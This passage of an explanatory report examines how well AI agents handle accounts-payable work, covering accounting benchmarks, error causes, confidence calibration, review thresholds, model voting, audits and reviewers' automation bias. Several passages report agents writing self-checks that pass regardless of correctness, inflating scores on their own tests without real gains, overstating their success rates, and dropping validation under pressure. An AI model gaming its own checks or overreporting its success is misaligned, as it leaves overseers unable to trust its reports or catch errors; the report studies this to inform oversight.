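Newer tests with long calculations support this. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) had agents build financial spreadsheets and found that performance fell sharply once a task needed more than a few chained calculations. The same group's second version, MBABench-2.0, includes a daily forecast of a company's finances over 3,653 days. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) points out that omitting a single $100 expense from the cash flow makes the figures wrong on every later day.

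### How often agents get the work right

APEX-Accounting is closer to a bookkeeper's ordinary work. Mercor, which builds tests for AI models, made it with Ramp. Forty-two accounting experts designed ten fictional companies, each at a month-end close, with an average of 73 files per company, some of which contradict each other by design. The 160 tasks include reconciling two sets of records, posting suppliers' bills, explaining differences from the budget, and calculating accruals (costs incurred but not yet recorded). For a typical task, the agent has to find and read seven or eight files.

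The experts wrote an average of about 14 yes-or-no criteria for each task, and a language model marked the final answers against them. Its marks agreed with the experts' majority view 97.1% of the time. The table shows the average share of criteria that the four best of nine models met.

| Model | Reconciliation | Data entry | Budget differences | Schedules and accruals | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
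| Claude Fable 5 | 59.4% | 58.6% | 56.8% | 51.0% | 56.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.8% | 57.9% | 57.2% | 46.4% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.3% | 52.4% | 50.2% | 46.5% | 51.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.2% | 48.7% | 51.9% | 38.1% | 48.0% |

These scores include partial credit, so they overstate how useful the agents would be to a finance manager, who can't use a reconciliation that is 56% right. Each model tried each task eight times. Muse Spark 1.1 got a fully correct answer at least once on 21.5% of tasks, the most of any model. GPT-5.6 Sol had the most tasks fully correct all eight times, but only 2.6%, or about four tasks. On 93 of the 160 tasks, no model ever got a fully correct answer.

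The errors are concentrated in some tasks, however. If Claude Fable 5 had met each criterion independently with a probability of 56.4%, it would have met all the criteria of a 14-criterion task about once in 3,000 tries. In fact it solved 20.1% of the tasks at least once in eight tries. The multiplication at the start of this section therefore underestimates the success rate on easy tasks and overestimates it on hard ones.

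These scores are a poor guide to how an agent would do on routine invoices, because Benchek and colleagues chose tasks on which three earlier models had scored low. They also left out tasks that require a person's involvement, although good clerks often avoid errors by asking questions. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria with a spending limit of $1 per task and 55.2% with a limit of $50. At the higher limit it spent an average of $32.36 per task, which is more than most companies would pay to reconcile a box invoice. Muse Spark 1.1 came within four percentage points of the 55.2% score for $5.25.

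Agents do much better on simpler questions. DualEntry, which sells accounting software, tests models on 101 questions, 13 of them on accounts payable. DualEntry's *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks* reports a best score of 66% in the first test. GPT-5.4 had reached 77.3% by March 2026, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) then ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first at 79.2%. A version of Grok led a later round and failed about one task in six.

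Each of the 101 questions is worth about one percentage point, so scores of 77.3% and 79.2% differ by only about two questions. A score near 80% has a standard error of about four points. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* gives the older Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 80.2% and the newer Opus 4.8 a score of 75.3%, a difference that is probably mostly noise. The rise from 66% to more than 80% is harder to explain by chance.

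Models scored above 90% on structured tasks and 50–62% on complex workflows, according to DualEntry's *Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark*. That gap is more useful to know than how the models ranked. Tests by independent researchers would be better evidence, because DualEntry sells accounting software and gains if customers conclude that a general-purpose model isn't enough. Digits, another vendor with the same incentive, reports 97.8% accuracy for its own product and at most 87% for general-purpose models.

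### Where the errors come from

MBABench-2.0 is the most informative about the causes of failure. Its 101 tasks require an agent to build a financial spreadsheet from instructions and data. Like invoice processing, this work depends on reading documents closely and following accounting practice. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex software, passed 16% of the tasks. A spreadsheet passed if its answers were correct and it met nearly all of the standards for layout, clarity and ease of change. When only correct answers were required, the best agent succeeded on 59% of the tasks of at least medium difficulty and 45% of the hardest group.

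Poeltl and colleagues then examined every attempt with a wrong answer and assigned it to one of five causes.

| Cause | Share of failed attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Paying a full month's salary every two weeks |
| Lack of professional judgement | 28% | Comparing a gross profit that includes other income with a budget figure that excludes it |
| Delivery and technical faults | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
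| Errors in building the spreadsheet | 11% | Including 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| No check on plausibility | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product grow past 100% |

The causes of failure vary by model. For the 12 agents built on Claude and GPT models, misreading and poor judgement caused 85% of the failed attempts, and faults in building or delivering the spreadsheet caused 13%. For the eight agents built on other models, the figures were 52% and 47%. The Claude and GPT agents failed on fewer tasks overall. Poeltl and colleagues conclude that stronger agents make far fewer building and delivery errors but don't make fewer errors of reading or judgement.

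Benchek and colleagues found a similar pattern in 74 low-scoring attempts by their three best models. A language model sorted these attempts into categories that accountants had helped to define. Depending on the model, 59% to 79% of the failures were reasoning errors, and none came from misusing the accounting software or other tools. In one case, Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 that a charity could spend only with the donor's written permission. It had found the right documents but accepted a report from the charity's own programme director as that permission.

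In another case, the books reconciled even though they were wrong. A law firm had paid outside lawyers $23,500. Under the firm's rules, this was an advance on a client's behalf, so it belonged in an asset account, not in expenses. Muse Spark 1.1 compared the firm's list of client advances with the asset account, found zero in both, and reported that the ledger needed no adjustment. They matched because the $23,500 was missing from both. The model had found the lawyers' bills but hadn't opened the document that explained how to treat them.

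Agents often add checks of their own, but these can pass even when the work is wrong. In one spreadsheet in MBABench-2.0, GPT-6 Astra forecast a figure as the average of the past five years and then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years, as an average always does. In dozens of other spreadsheets, a summary cell could show "OK" even when some of the checks behind it had stopped working. An accounts payable agent could similarly confirm that its entry of $1,840.00 equals 100 boxes at $18.40, but this doesn't show that 100 was the right quantity.

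Some agents also never look at the accounts. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) put 11 models in charge of a simulated lending company for 132 months. Each month the agent could close the books, try to raise money, or do nothing. The simulator did the bookkeeping, so closing the books only meant choosing to receive accurate accounts. Two experienced finance professionals closed the books in 94.3% of months, while the models' averages ranged from 0% to 28.1%. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99.1% of months. Both professionals kept the company solvent to the end, but the models did so in only 16% of their runs.

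Closing the books doesn't by itself explain who survived. Claude Haiku 4.5 closed them in 26.4% of months and a large Qwen model never did, but each survived one run in five. The professionals may also have known the simulator well, since their stated experience matches that of the two experts who had checked its accounts. Still, the test identifies a risk that single-task tests can't detect. An agent that can reconcile an account correctly may not start unless someone schedules the work.

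### When nobody has written the rule down

In most of these tests, the agent's files contain what it needs. But a clerk's work also depends on rules that colleagues know but haven't written down, such as whether to pay for surplus boxes. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could discover such rules by asking. The model had to interview a simulated member of staff, who revealed details only when asked, and then build an agent for the business.

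One of the seven tasks was to build an agent that checks suppliers' invoices against contracts and company policy and flags any that a person should review. The researchers withheld the decision rule and removed every example of several kinds of fault from the data available while building the agent, so the model had to ask what to look for. They ran the finished agent on 60 new invoices. Flagging the right invoices counted for 60% of the score, and the rest was for naming the fault and giving a useful reason.

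The researchers had each model build the agent three times and, for each invoice, counted only the lowest of the three scores. This measures whether a company could rely on a good result from a single build. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results on the invoice task in two kinds of software, with and without instructions to test and improve its agent before submitting it.

| Software used for building | Without instructions to test | With instructions to test |
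|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own | 97.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude Code | 55.2% | 81.9% |

The same model could therefore build an invoice screener that was almost always right, or a set of screeners that no company should rely on. The instructions to test don't explain the difference. They helped in one program and hurt in the other, and their effect across all seven tasks was no larger than chance variation. Each cell had only three builds, so one bad build can lower a score sharply.

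The models' own tests did little to reveal problems. In 65% of the builds that used self-testing in the researchers' software, the model reached a near-perfect score on tests it had written, usually with fewer than ten cases. In one build on the invoice task, Claude Opus 4.8 improved its score on its own tests by 54.9 percentage points, but its score on the 60 new invoices didn't change. A company that lets an agent write its own acceptance test could easily be misled in the same way.

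Two people each scored 0.99 out of 1 on the invoice task, while three builds by Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.72. The people had access to Opus 4.8 as an assistant, so the comparison is between a person with the model and the model alone. People also asked better questions, uncovering 83% of the requirements across the tasks, compared with 65% for Claude Opus 5, the best model.

Builds in which the model uncovered more requirements scored higher (a correlation of 0.34 within each task), but mainly because the strongest models both asked more questions and built better. Among models of similar ability, the link was weak, so better questions alone may not close the gap. The models were also too willing to accept bad answers. When the simulated staff member pressed them to drop validation, they gave in every time the researchers could measure it.

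An agent that learns from corrections faces a harder version of this task. It learns a rule only after it has broken the rule and someone has noticed. Like the models in the test, it may have no examples of some kinds of fault. If no supplier has ever billed the company twice for the same boxes under two invoice numbers, the agent will have no past correction from which to learn to check for it.

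### Are people any better?

A company deciding whether to use an agent needs to know how often its clerks make mistakes. Most of these tests don't measure that. AccountingBench compares agents with an accountant's books and APEX-Accounting with experts' answers, so the human work counts as correct by definition. The invoice task in AppSci-Bench gives people and models the same test, but the two human participants were designing a system, not processing invoices all day.

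Experts aren't perfectly consistent either. Three experts who marked the same answers in APEX-Accounting, using criteria written to be clear, agreed 92.8% of the time. People also make expensive mistakes. Poeltl and colleagues recall that when Barclays bought parts of Lehman Brothers in 2008, a junior associate working from an unclear spreadsheet caused the bank to buy 179 assets it didn't want.

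There is little independent evidence on error rates in manual invoice processing. Figures on duplicate payments often come from companies that sell payment-checking products, such as Trustmi, and duplicates are only one kind of mistake. A company would do better to measure its own error rate. It could have clerks and the agent process the same few hundred invoices separately, then ask a senior accountant to settle every disagreement without knowing which answer was the agent's. The accountant would also need to check a sample of the invoices where the clerks and the agent agreed, because both could be wrong.

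Agents and clerks with the same error rate could make different kinds of errors. Ten clerks who get 1.5% of invoices wrong will probably make many unrelated mistakes, while an agent with the same rate might give every invoice from one supplier the wrong tax code. That is worse for the supplier's account and the tax return, but easier to fix, because once someone notices one wrong invoice, they can find the rest with a single search.

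### Which errors can corrections cure?

Corrections are most likely to fix errors about local conventions. General training cannot teach a model that a particular company pays for surplus boxes it keeps, or that it records their cost under packaging. A clerk who corrects the agent and explains why supplies the missing fact, which the agent can use when the same situation comes up again. The best evidence is the bank trial by Shu and colleagues, in which experts' overrides taught the agent conventions such as how to record base pay and greatly raised its pass rate on unseen cases.

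Agents don't always follow the conventions they are given, though. Every agent in MBABench-2.0 received written house standards, but agents still applied the presentation rules inconsistently. If an agent ignores a correct note it already has, repeating the correction may not help. Developers would then have to turn the rule into a fixed check that runs on every entry.

Corrections can prevent only some misreadings. If a supplier's invoice layout causes the error, one correction can prevent it every month. If the agent misreads an unusual sentence in a contract, the correction fixes that entry, but the agent learns little else from it because the next contract will use different words. In MBABench-2.0, seven agents reported a balance of 933.6 million when the question asked for a movement of 26.4 million. A reviewer could add a note about that question, but a model cannot reliably follow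 the general lesson to read more carefully.

Errors of judgement on new cases are the hardest to fix. After the charity example, a reviewer could add the rule that a programme director's report is not a donor's permission. That would prevent the same mistake and perhaps a few similar ones, but it wouldn't help the agent decide whether an e-mail from the donor's lawyer counts as permission. Some judgements become conventions once a company has made them often enough, but new cases have no correction to cover them yet. Benchek and colleagues expect progress on these errors to come mainly from better models, including training in accounting that teaches them to notice contradictions and refuse entries the evidence doesn't support.

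None of these benchmarks directly tests whether agents improve with correction, because none lets an agent work for months while people correct it. Benchek and colleagues modelled one of their two sets of agent software on Ramp's, but left out its specialised skills and self-learning loops. Their scores therefore describe an agent on its first day at a company. How much a year of corrections would improve the same agent depends on what share of its errors come from the company's own conventions, and that share probably varies a great deal between companies.

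Suppose an agent gets 50 of 1,000 invoices wrong, 30 because it doesn't know a convention and 20 because of misreading or poor judgement. If corrections remove 27 of the first group and 3 of the second, 20 errors remain, and the error rate falls from 5% to 2%. Misreading and poor judgement now cause 85% of the errors, up from 40%, so further corrections are unlikely to prevent most of the errors that remain.

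## Which cases should a person see?

A correction helps with later invoices, but someone still has to catch this month's errors before they reach the ledger. Checking 100,000 invoices a year at 45 seconds each takes 1,250 hours and costs $50,000 at $40 an hour, and most of that time goes to invoices that were already right. Companies therefore review only some cases, often chosen by a confidence score, which is the agent's stated probability that an output is right.

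### What a review is worth

Let p be the confidence score, L the loss if the company acts on a wrong output, d the share of errors that reviewers catch, and r the cost of a review. A review prevents the loss only if the output is wrong, which has a probability of 1 − p, and the reviewer notices. It is worth its cost when:

(1 − p) × L × d > r

Solving for p gives the review threshold, the score below which a case should go to a person:

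p < 1 − r / (L × d)

At $40 an hour, the 45 seconds that *MADP* reports for a review cost $0.50. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, as in the earlier example of 1,000 invoices, the thresholds are:

| Loss from an error | Review if the score is below |
|---|---|
| $1 | 28.6% |
| $10 | 92.9% |
| $100 | 99.3% |
| $1,000 | 99.93% |

*MADP* typically sets its thresholds between 80% and 90%, depending on the type of document, the supplier's reliability, the importance of the field and the company's tolerance for risk. At the costs assumed here, a 90% threshold makes sense when an error costs about $7, and an 80% threshold when it costs about $3.60. Using 90% for every invoice would send some to review needlessly and miss others that need it. A clerk would review an invoice with a score of 85% and a possible loss of $2, even though the 50-cent review prevents only 21 cents of losses on average. An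 invoice with a score of 95% and a possible loss of $100 would go unreviewed, though a review would prevent $3.50 of losses on average.

Lower thresholds make more sense when reviews are slow. If a clerk needs ten minutes to settle an exception, r is $6.67, and the threshold for a $100 loss falls from 99.3% to 90.5%.

The loss is usually not the amount of the invoice. If the company pays for 100 boxes instead of 105, the supplier will ask for the other $92.00, and the real loss is perhaps 15 minutes of a clerk's time, or $10. If the invoice carries a fraudster's bank account number, the company could lose all $1,932.00, which puts the threshold at 99.96%. The agent therefore needs a separate score for each field, and a person should open the invoice when the fields together justify it:

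Σ (1 − p_i) × L_i × d_i > r

Errors that the agent will repeat also cost more. A wrong ledger account that takes $10 to fix costs $120 if the agent repeats it every month for a year and someone has to fix each entry. That raises the threshold from 92.9% to 99.4%, so a new supplier's first invoice is worth checking even when the score is high.

The rule so far ignores the harm that reviewers do. Suppose they spoil a share f of the correct entries they see, and each spoiled entry costs as much as a missed error. A review is then worthwhile when:

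(1 − p) × L × d − p × L × f > r

With f at 0.5%, the threshold for a $100 loss falls from 99.3% to 98.6%. However large the loss, the threshold can't rise above d/(d + f), or about 99.3%, because above that score reviewers would spoil more entries than they repaired. A $50,000 payment with a score of 99.9% may still need checking, but by a more reliable method than a 45-second review.

### What a confidence score has to mean

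These thresholds are useful only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the outputs with a score of 95% turn out right, and so on for every other score. A company can check this by grouping past invoices by score and counting how many were right. In this invented example, the agent gave 1,000 invoices a score of 95%:

| Invoices with a score of 95% | Number | Right | Share right |
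|---|---|---|---|
| From known suppliers | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| From new suppliers | 100 | 68 | 68% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated on average but wrong for both known and new suppliers. If an error costs $10, the threshold is 92.9%, and nobody reviews any of these invoices. This is right for known suppliers, where a review would save 14 cents, but wrong for new suppliers, where it would save $2.24.

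The company could calibrate the scores separately for new suppliers, but the same problem can recur within that group. *Learning from Accountants* points out that a score of 90% means the agent would be right in nine out of ten "comparable" cases, but that invoices differ in too many ways for "comparable" to have a clear meaning. If a company divides its invoices by supplier, layout, amount and type of purchase, most groups soon become too small to measure the agent's accuracy. The first bill from a foreign patent lawyer may have no comparable cases.

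### How accurate are stated scores?

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%.

In one test, the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. They guessed a person's age at death from the person's sex and an age the person had already reached, and stated the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. The researchers calculated the true probability from US life tables. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, but the true figure was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%. If invoices follow the same pattern, the agent's confidence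 scores will be too low on routine invoices and too high on unusual ones, so reviewers would spend time on the wrong cases.

The scores were also coarse. In the same test, multiples of 5% made up 61% of the scores from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and 91% of the scores from other models. An agent whose highest scores are 95% and 100% can't distinguish a 99% chance of being right from a 99.9% chance. Under the review rule, if an error costs between about $71 and $714, a person should review the case at 99% but not at 99.9%.

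Newer models do better, though not uniformly. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them designed to be unanswerable without inside knowledge. They used the Brier score, where p_i is the stated probability for answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as the one human tester, who scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than older Gemini models, so a company that switches to a newer, cheaper model should recheck its thresholds.

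Five of the models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the expected result of guessing at random and stating 25% every time. Even a perfectly calibrated model can score worse than that. For example, a model that states 70% for every answer and is right 70% of the time scores 0.21. It would still be useless for choosing cases to review, because it states the same confidence for all of them.

Scores for whole tasks can be much less accurate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a success rate of 77% but succeeded only 22% of the time. Calibration was best when the researchers asked the agent to look for faults in the work. Document software can also give scores that are too low. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) reports an average score of 0.781 on account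 statements where auditors found every extracted value correct. A threshold of 80–90% would probably have sent many of those values to a person unnecessarily.

### Scores for invoice fields

To judge whether a score is good enough to let some cases skip review, a company needs two numbers for each threshold t. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) defines them as follows, where c is the score:

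Coverage(t) = P(c ≥ t)

Risk(t) = average loss among cases with c ≥ t

Either number can mislead without the other. Software that posts only the easiest invoice in every thousand could make no errors and still save almost no work. The paper also recommends reporting critical errors among the accepted items separately, because an average counts a misspelt street name and a wrong account number equally.

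*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the Singapore bank OCBC, measured coverage on invoices and advertising orders. The models read images of the documents and wrote a confidence score for each field. The table shows what share of the fields from real invoices could skip review while errors among them stayed within a limit. The first three rows are for the model Qwen3.6-27B.

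| Score used | At most 5% wrong | At most 10% wrong | At most 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among five answers from the same model | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.3% | 1.6% | 12.2% |
| Combined score | 20.7% | 39.3% | 58.0% |
| Combined score with a second model | 28.1% | 49.4% | 66.5% |

Stated confidence was nearly useless here because right and wrong fields received similar scores. In one case, a model mistook the document's print date for its date of issue and gave a stated confidence of 0.943. The combined score for the same field was 0.083.

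The combined score comes from a small program trained on fields with known correct values. Its inputs include image sharpness, whether separate text-recognition software finds the same characters, and whether the value is in its usual place on similar past documents. The most influential input was the number of similar past layouts the software could find. The score is therefore lower for unfamiliar layouts, as it should be for the new suppliers in the invented example.

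*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) found much the same with GPT-4o. Kumar measured how often a correct field gets a higher score than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Stated confidence reached 0.692, and a combination of 40 signals reached 0.928. Kumar then used cases with known answers to recalibrate the combined score, bringing each score closer to the share of fields that were correct at that score. This cut the average gap between scores and actual accuracy from 0.199 to 0.034. The test covered only 267 fields, so the 99.1% accuracy in the top group of scores is too imprecise to set a threshold for large payments.

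Neither result is good enough to let an agent pay invoices without a person checking them. If each of ten fields has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, only 35% of invoices are entirely right. But the real invoices in Jin and colleagues' test were difficult, and Qwen extracted only 52% of the fields correctly in the first place. A model that read them better would leave fewer errors to detect with the score.

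### When several models agree

Agreement among several models is a popular substitute for a confidence score. *MADP* can have several models read the same document. It then raises the score of any value they agree on and sends disagreements to a person. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, go further and let a majority vote decide the answer. Their company, Lyzr, sells agent software.

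If each of five agents is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

That is about one error in 860 decisions instead of one in 20. The paper reports 3.4 errors per million with up to 13 agents, and presents this as a test result from three kinds of business work, including invoice reconciliation. But its appendix calculates the figure from the formula for independent errors rather than by counting mistakes. For 13 agents, the formula gives about 1 per million.

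The paper also has a formula for errors that are not independent. The correlation ρ is 0 if the agents' errors are unrelated and 1 if they all fail on the same cases:

P(vote is wrong) = (1 − ρ) × P(wrong if independent) + ρ × p_e

Here p_e is the error rate of a single agent. With p_e at 5%, the formula gives:

| Correlation | Five agents | Thirteen agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 0.0001% |
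| 0.08 | 0.51% | 0.40% |
| 0.77 | 3.88% | 3.85% |

The correlation of 0.08 is the paper's own estimate for models from different companies. Even at that level, 13 agents make about 4,000 errors per million, over a thousand times the reported rate. Patel and colleagues also claim that 11 agents could reach 3.4 errors per million at a correlation of 0.99, but their formula gives nearly 5% at that correlation.

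The 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. That figure is probably too high for invoices, because some events surprise every forecaster. But models share mistakes on factual questions too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. More accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated.

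Voting works well against random slips. In one of Patel and colleagues' examples, five agents checked an invoice against a contract, and four outvoted the one that had added up a column wrongly. But if all five read a stored note that says to pay every invoice in full, they will agree to pay for boxes that the warehouse sent back.

Disagreement between models is still a good reason to have a person review a case. When Jin and colleagues added a second model to their combined score, the share of fields that could skip review rose from about 40% to 49% on real invoices. But a company that reviews only disagreements will miss the errors that both models make. If two models each get 50 of 1,000 invoices wrong, both are wrong on about 6 invoices when the correlation between their errors is 0.08, and on about 39 when it is 0.77.

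### When the numbers add up

Arithmetic checks catch misread totals with little computation and don't depend on a model's confidence in its output. When a check passes, *MADP* raises the confidence scores of the fields involved to near certainty, even if the model's confidence was moderate.

That is reasonable for checking whether the software read those figures correctly. But the figures also add up when the agent proposes the wrong quantity or the wrong ledger account. They add up on a forged invoice too, because a fraudster can copy a real one and change only the bank details. Bank account numbers often contain check digits that expose typing errors, but the fraudster's account number is real, so it passes too.

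The arithmetic check can miss an overpayment even when the amounts are copied correctly. If the company has already paid a $500 deposit on the boxes, the invoice total is still $1,932.00, but the amount due is $1,432.00. An agent that pays the total would pass the check but overpay by $500.

Jin and colleagues found that such rules added little to the combined score in their tests because most wrong values were well formed, such as a real date from the wrong part of the page. They expect the rules to help more on documents with check digits. An accounts payable agent should therefore raise its confidence only in the fields that a check covers, and leave the scores for the supplier, bank account and coding unchanged.

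### Auditing the cases that nobody flagged

All these methods can give a high score to a wrong invoice, so the company also has to audit a random sample of the invoices it would otherwise post without review. By the review rule, each audit costs more than it is likely to save on that invoice, but the audits show whether the company can trust the scores.

Suppose the true error rate among unflagged invoices is q. The chance that n randomly chosen invoices contain no errors is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean sample, known as the 95% upper bound:

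q ≈ 3/n

| Audited invoices, all correct | Error rate is probably below | Cost at $0.50 each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | $50 |
| 300 | 1% | $150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $1,500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $15,000 |

Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no errors, or about 4,700 if one case has an error. A company would need roughly 880,000 cases with no errors to support a claim of 3.4 errors per million.

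Time will limit a small company's audits before money does. A company that has 850 unflagged invoices a month and audits a tenth of them needs almost three years to audit 3,000. It might settle for showing that the error rate is below 1%, which takes three and a half months, and keep reviewing every payment large enough to make that rate unacceptable.

The calculation also assumes that auditors notice every error. If they catch only 70%, the bound becomes 3/(0.7n), and the company needs about 4,300 clean cases to show a rate below 0.1%. If they all overlook the same kind of error, checking more cases won't reveal it. An auditor should therefore open the order and the goods receipt and decide on the right entry before looking at the agent's.

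A clean record applies only to the kind of invoice that produced it. When the box supplier redesigns its invoice, the count for that supplier has to restart, because the agent may now read the ordered quantity instead of the delivered one. Jin and colleagues consider this a minor problem for a bank, since new layouts are rare, receive low scores at first and become familiar after a few documents. Policy changes are harder to detect. When the company starts recording boxes under another ledger account, the scores may stay high, so the company has to restart the count for those entries itself.

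A further problem is that an agent that learns from corrections keeps changing during the audit. If a vendor retrains the model every day, 85 audits a month are spread over about 30 versions, or about three per version. That is enough to measure how well the updating process works as a whole, but not to show that today's version is safe. The company also needs to test every update on a fixed set of old invoices with known answers, as the Canadian bank's system did with its earlier cases.

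### From advising to acting alone

Companies can also use audit results to decide how much an agent may do without approval. Help Net Security's *AWS gives its ERP agent deny-by-default rules and a separate identity* (2026) describes a framework from Amazon's cloud business for companies that run SAP's accounting software. An agent starts by advising while people take every action. It then acts under supervision, and finally resolves cases alone when its confidence is above a set threshold. It still e-mails a person and waits if the amount is large or its confidence is low. One manufacturer uses the framework for more than $250 million of tooling purchases. The agent prepares journal entries, and the finance department approves them.

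Amazon's advice is to expand automation only as fast as trust grows, which leaves open what should count as evidence. A company could set requirements like these, with the numbers taken from the table of audits:

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to move up |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Proposes an entry, which a clerk then makes | 300 cases without a serious error, judged against entries that clerks made before seeing the proposal |
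| Act under supervision | Prepares the entry, which a clerk approves before posting | 3,000 randomly chosen cases without a serious error in a full audit |
| Act alone | Posts entries whose scores are above the review threshold | None, but random audits continue |

Clerks' approvals can't replace the full audit before the second promotion, because some approved cases contain errors that the clerks missed. Promotion should also apply to one kind of case at a time. An agent might post the box supplier's routine invoices on its own while only advising on legal bills.

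Before anything goes wrong, the company needs a rule for returning an agent to supervision. Suppose an agent earned its independence with an error rate of 0.1%, and the company looks at the latest 300 audits. If the rate hasn't changed, two or more errors would turn up only about 4% of the time. If it has risen to 1%, they would turn up about 80% of the time. Returning the agent to supervision after two errors in 300 would therefore catch most increases of that size with few false alarms. A single error that could have sent money to the wrong account should also be enough.

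At 85 audits a month, however, collecting 300 takes more than three months. Other signals can reveal drift, a gradual change in the invoices or in the agent's behaviour, sooner. Amazon's framework alerts staff when the agent's performance departs from its usual pattern. For invoices, that might mean a sudden rise in the share that go to review, a ledger account the agent has started using much more often, or a run of complaints from suppliers.

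## Do people catch the agent's errors, and what is lost when they stop checking?

Returning an agent to supervision helps only if its supervisors notice its errors. The examples so far have assumed that reviewers catch 70% of them, which may be optimistic. In a 2025 experiment, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked doctors to review them. The doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on automated checks of clinical notes. If invoice reviewers caught only 30%, an agent that got 50 of 1,000 invoices wrong would put 35 errors in the ledger instead of 15.

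One cause is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should make them doubt it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which studies AI systems that look for security flaws in software, summarises the research on people and distinguishes two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when a clerk pays for 100 boxes because the agent proposed it. An error of omission is missing a problem the machine didn't flag, such as a deposit the company has already paid.

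### How readily people accept a wrong answer

The emissions experiment in *Bias in the Loop* resembles invoice checking. Its 2,784 participants, US adults recruited online, missed more errors when corrections took extra effort. Offering some of them a bonus for good work had no consistent effect on accuracy.

Those participants had little reason to care about the figures. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker where experts did work that matched their jobs, and all four studies that found no evidence of bias were of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of the effect seems to vary with the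 task, the interface and how accountable people are.

Accounts clerks should catch more errors than online workers because they know the suppliers and have to answer for mistakes, but they may still miss many. The doctors in Biro's experiment were also experts, and they missed most of the errors.

People may check an agent's work less because the agent can learn. In research described by the University of Illinois's business school (Gies Business, 2025), accountants and auditors were more likely to trust advice from an algorithm that learns than from one that doesn't, especially when the outcome was hard to predict. If a vendor advertises that its agent improves with every correction, clerks may check its work less carefully before it has improved at all.

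### Why rare errors are harder to catch

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The students were told what share of the images in each block was cancerous, and got no feedback during the main part of the test. They missed a larger share of the cancerous cells when those cells were rarer. When one cell in ten was cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

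Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and others have found it in radiology and airport baggage screening. People lean towards the answer that is usually right. Blood cells are harder to judge than most invoices, because a clerk can open the goods receipt and settle the matter. But the clerk first has to suspect that something is wrong, and suspicion becomes less reliable as errors become rarer. Suppose something looks odd on 60% of wrong invoices and on 5% of correct ones:

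| Agent's error rate | Odd-looking and wrong, per 1,000 | Odd-looking but correct, per 1,000 | Chance that an odd-looking invoice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 47.5 | 39% |
| 1% | 6 | 49.5 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 50 | 1.2% |

At an error rate of 0.1%, a clerk would investigate about 84 odd-looking invoices for every error found. At ten minutes each, this takes 14 hours and costs $560. A clerk who learns not to investigate them saves the company money if the typical error costs $10, but will also let through a forged bank account number.

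When reviewers become less vigilant, more errors don't necessarily reach the ledger. If the agent improves from 50 errors per 1,000 invoices to 10, and reviewers go from catching 70% of them to catching 30%, the number that reach the ledger still falls from 15 to 7. The danger is that the agent gets worse again, for instance after a faulty update. If it returns to 50 errors while reviewers still catch only 30%, 35 reach the ledger, more than twice as many as at the start.

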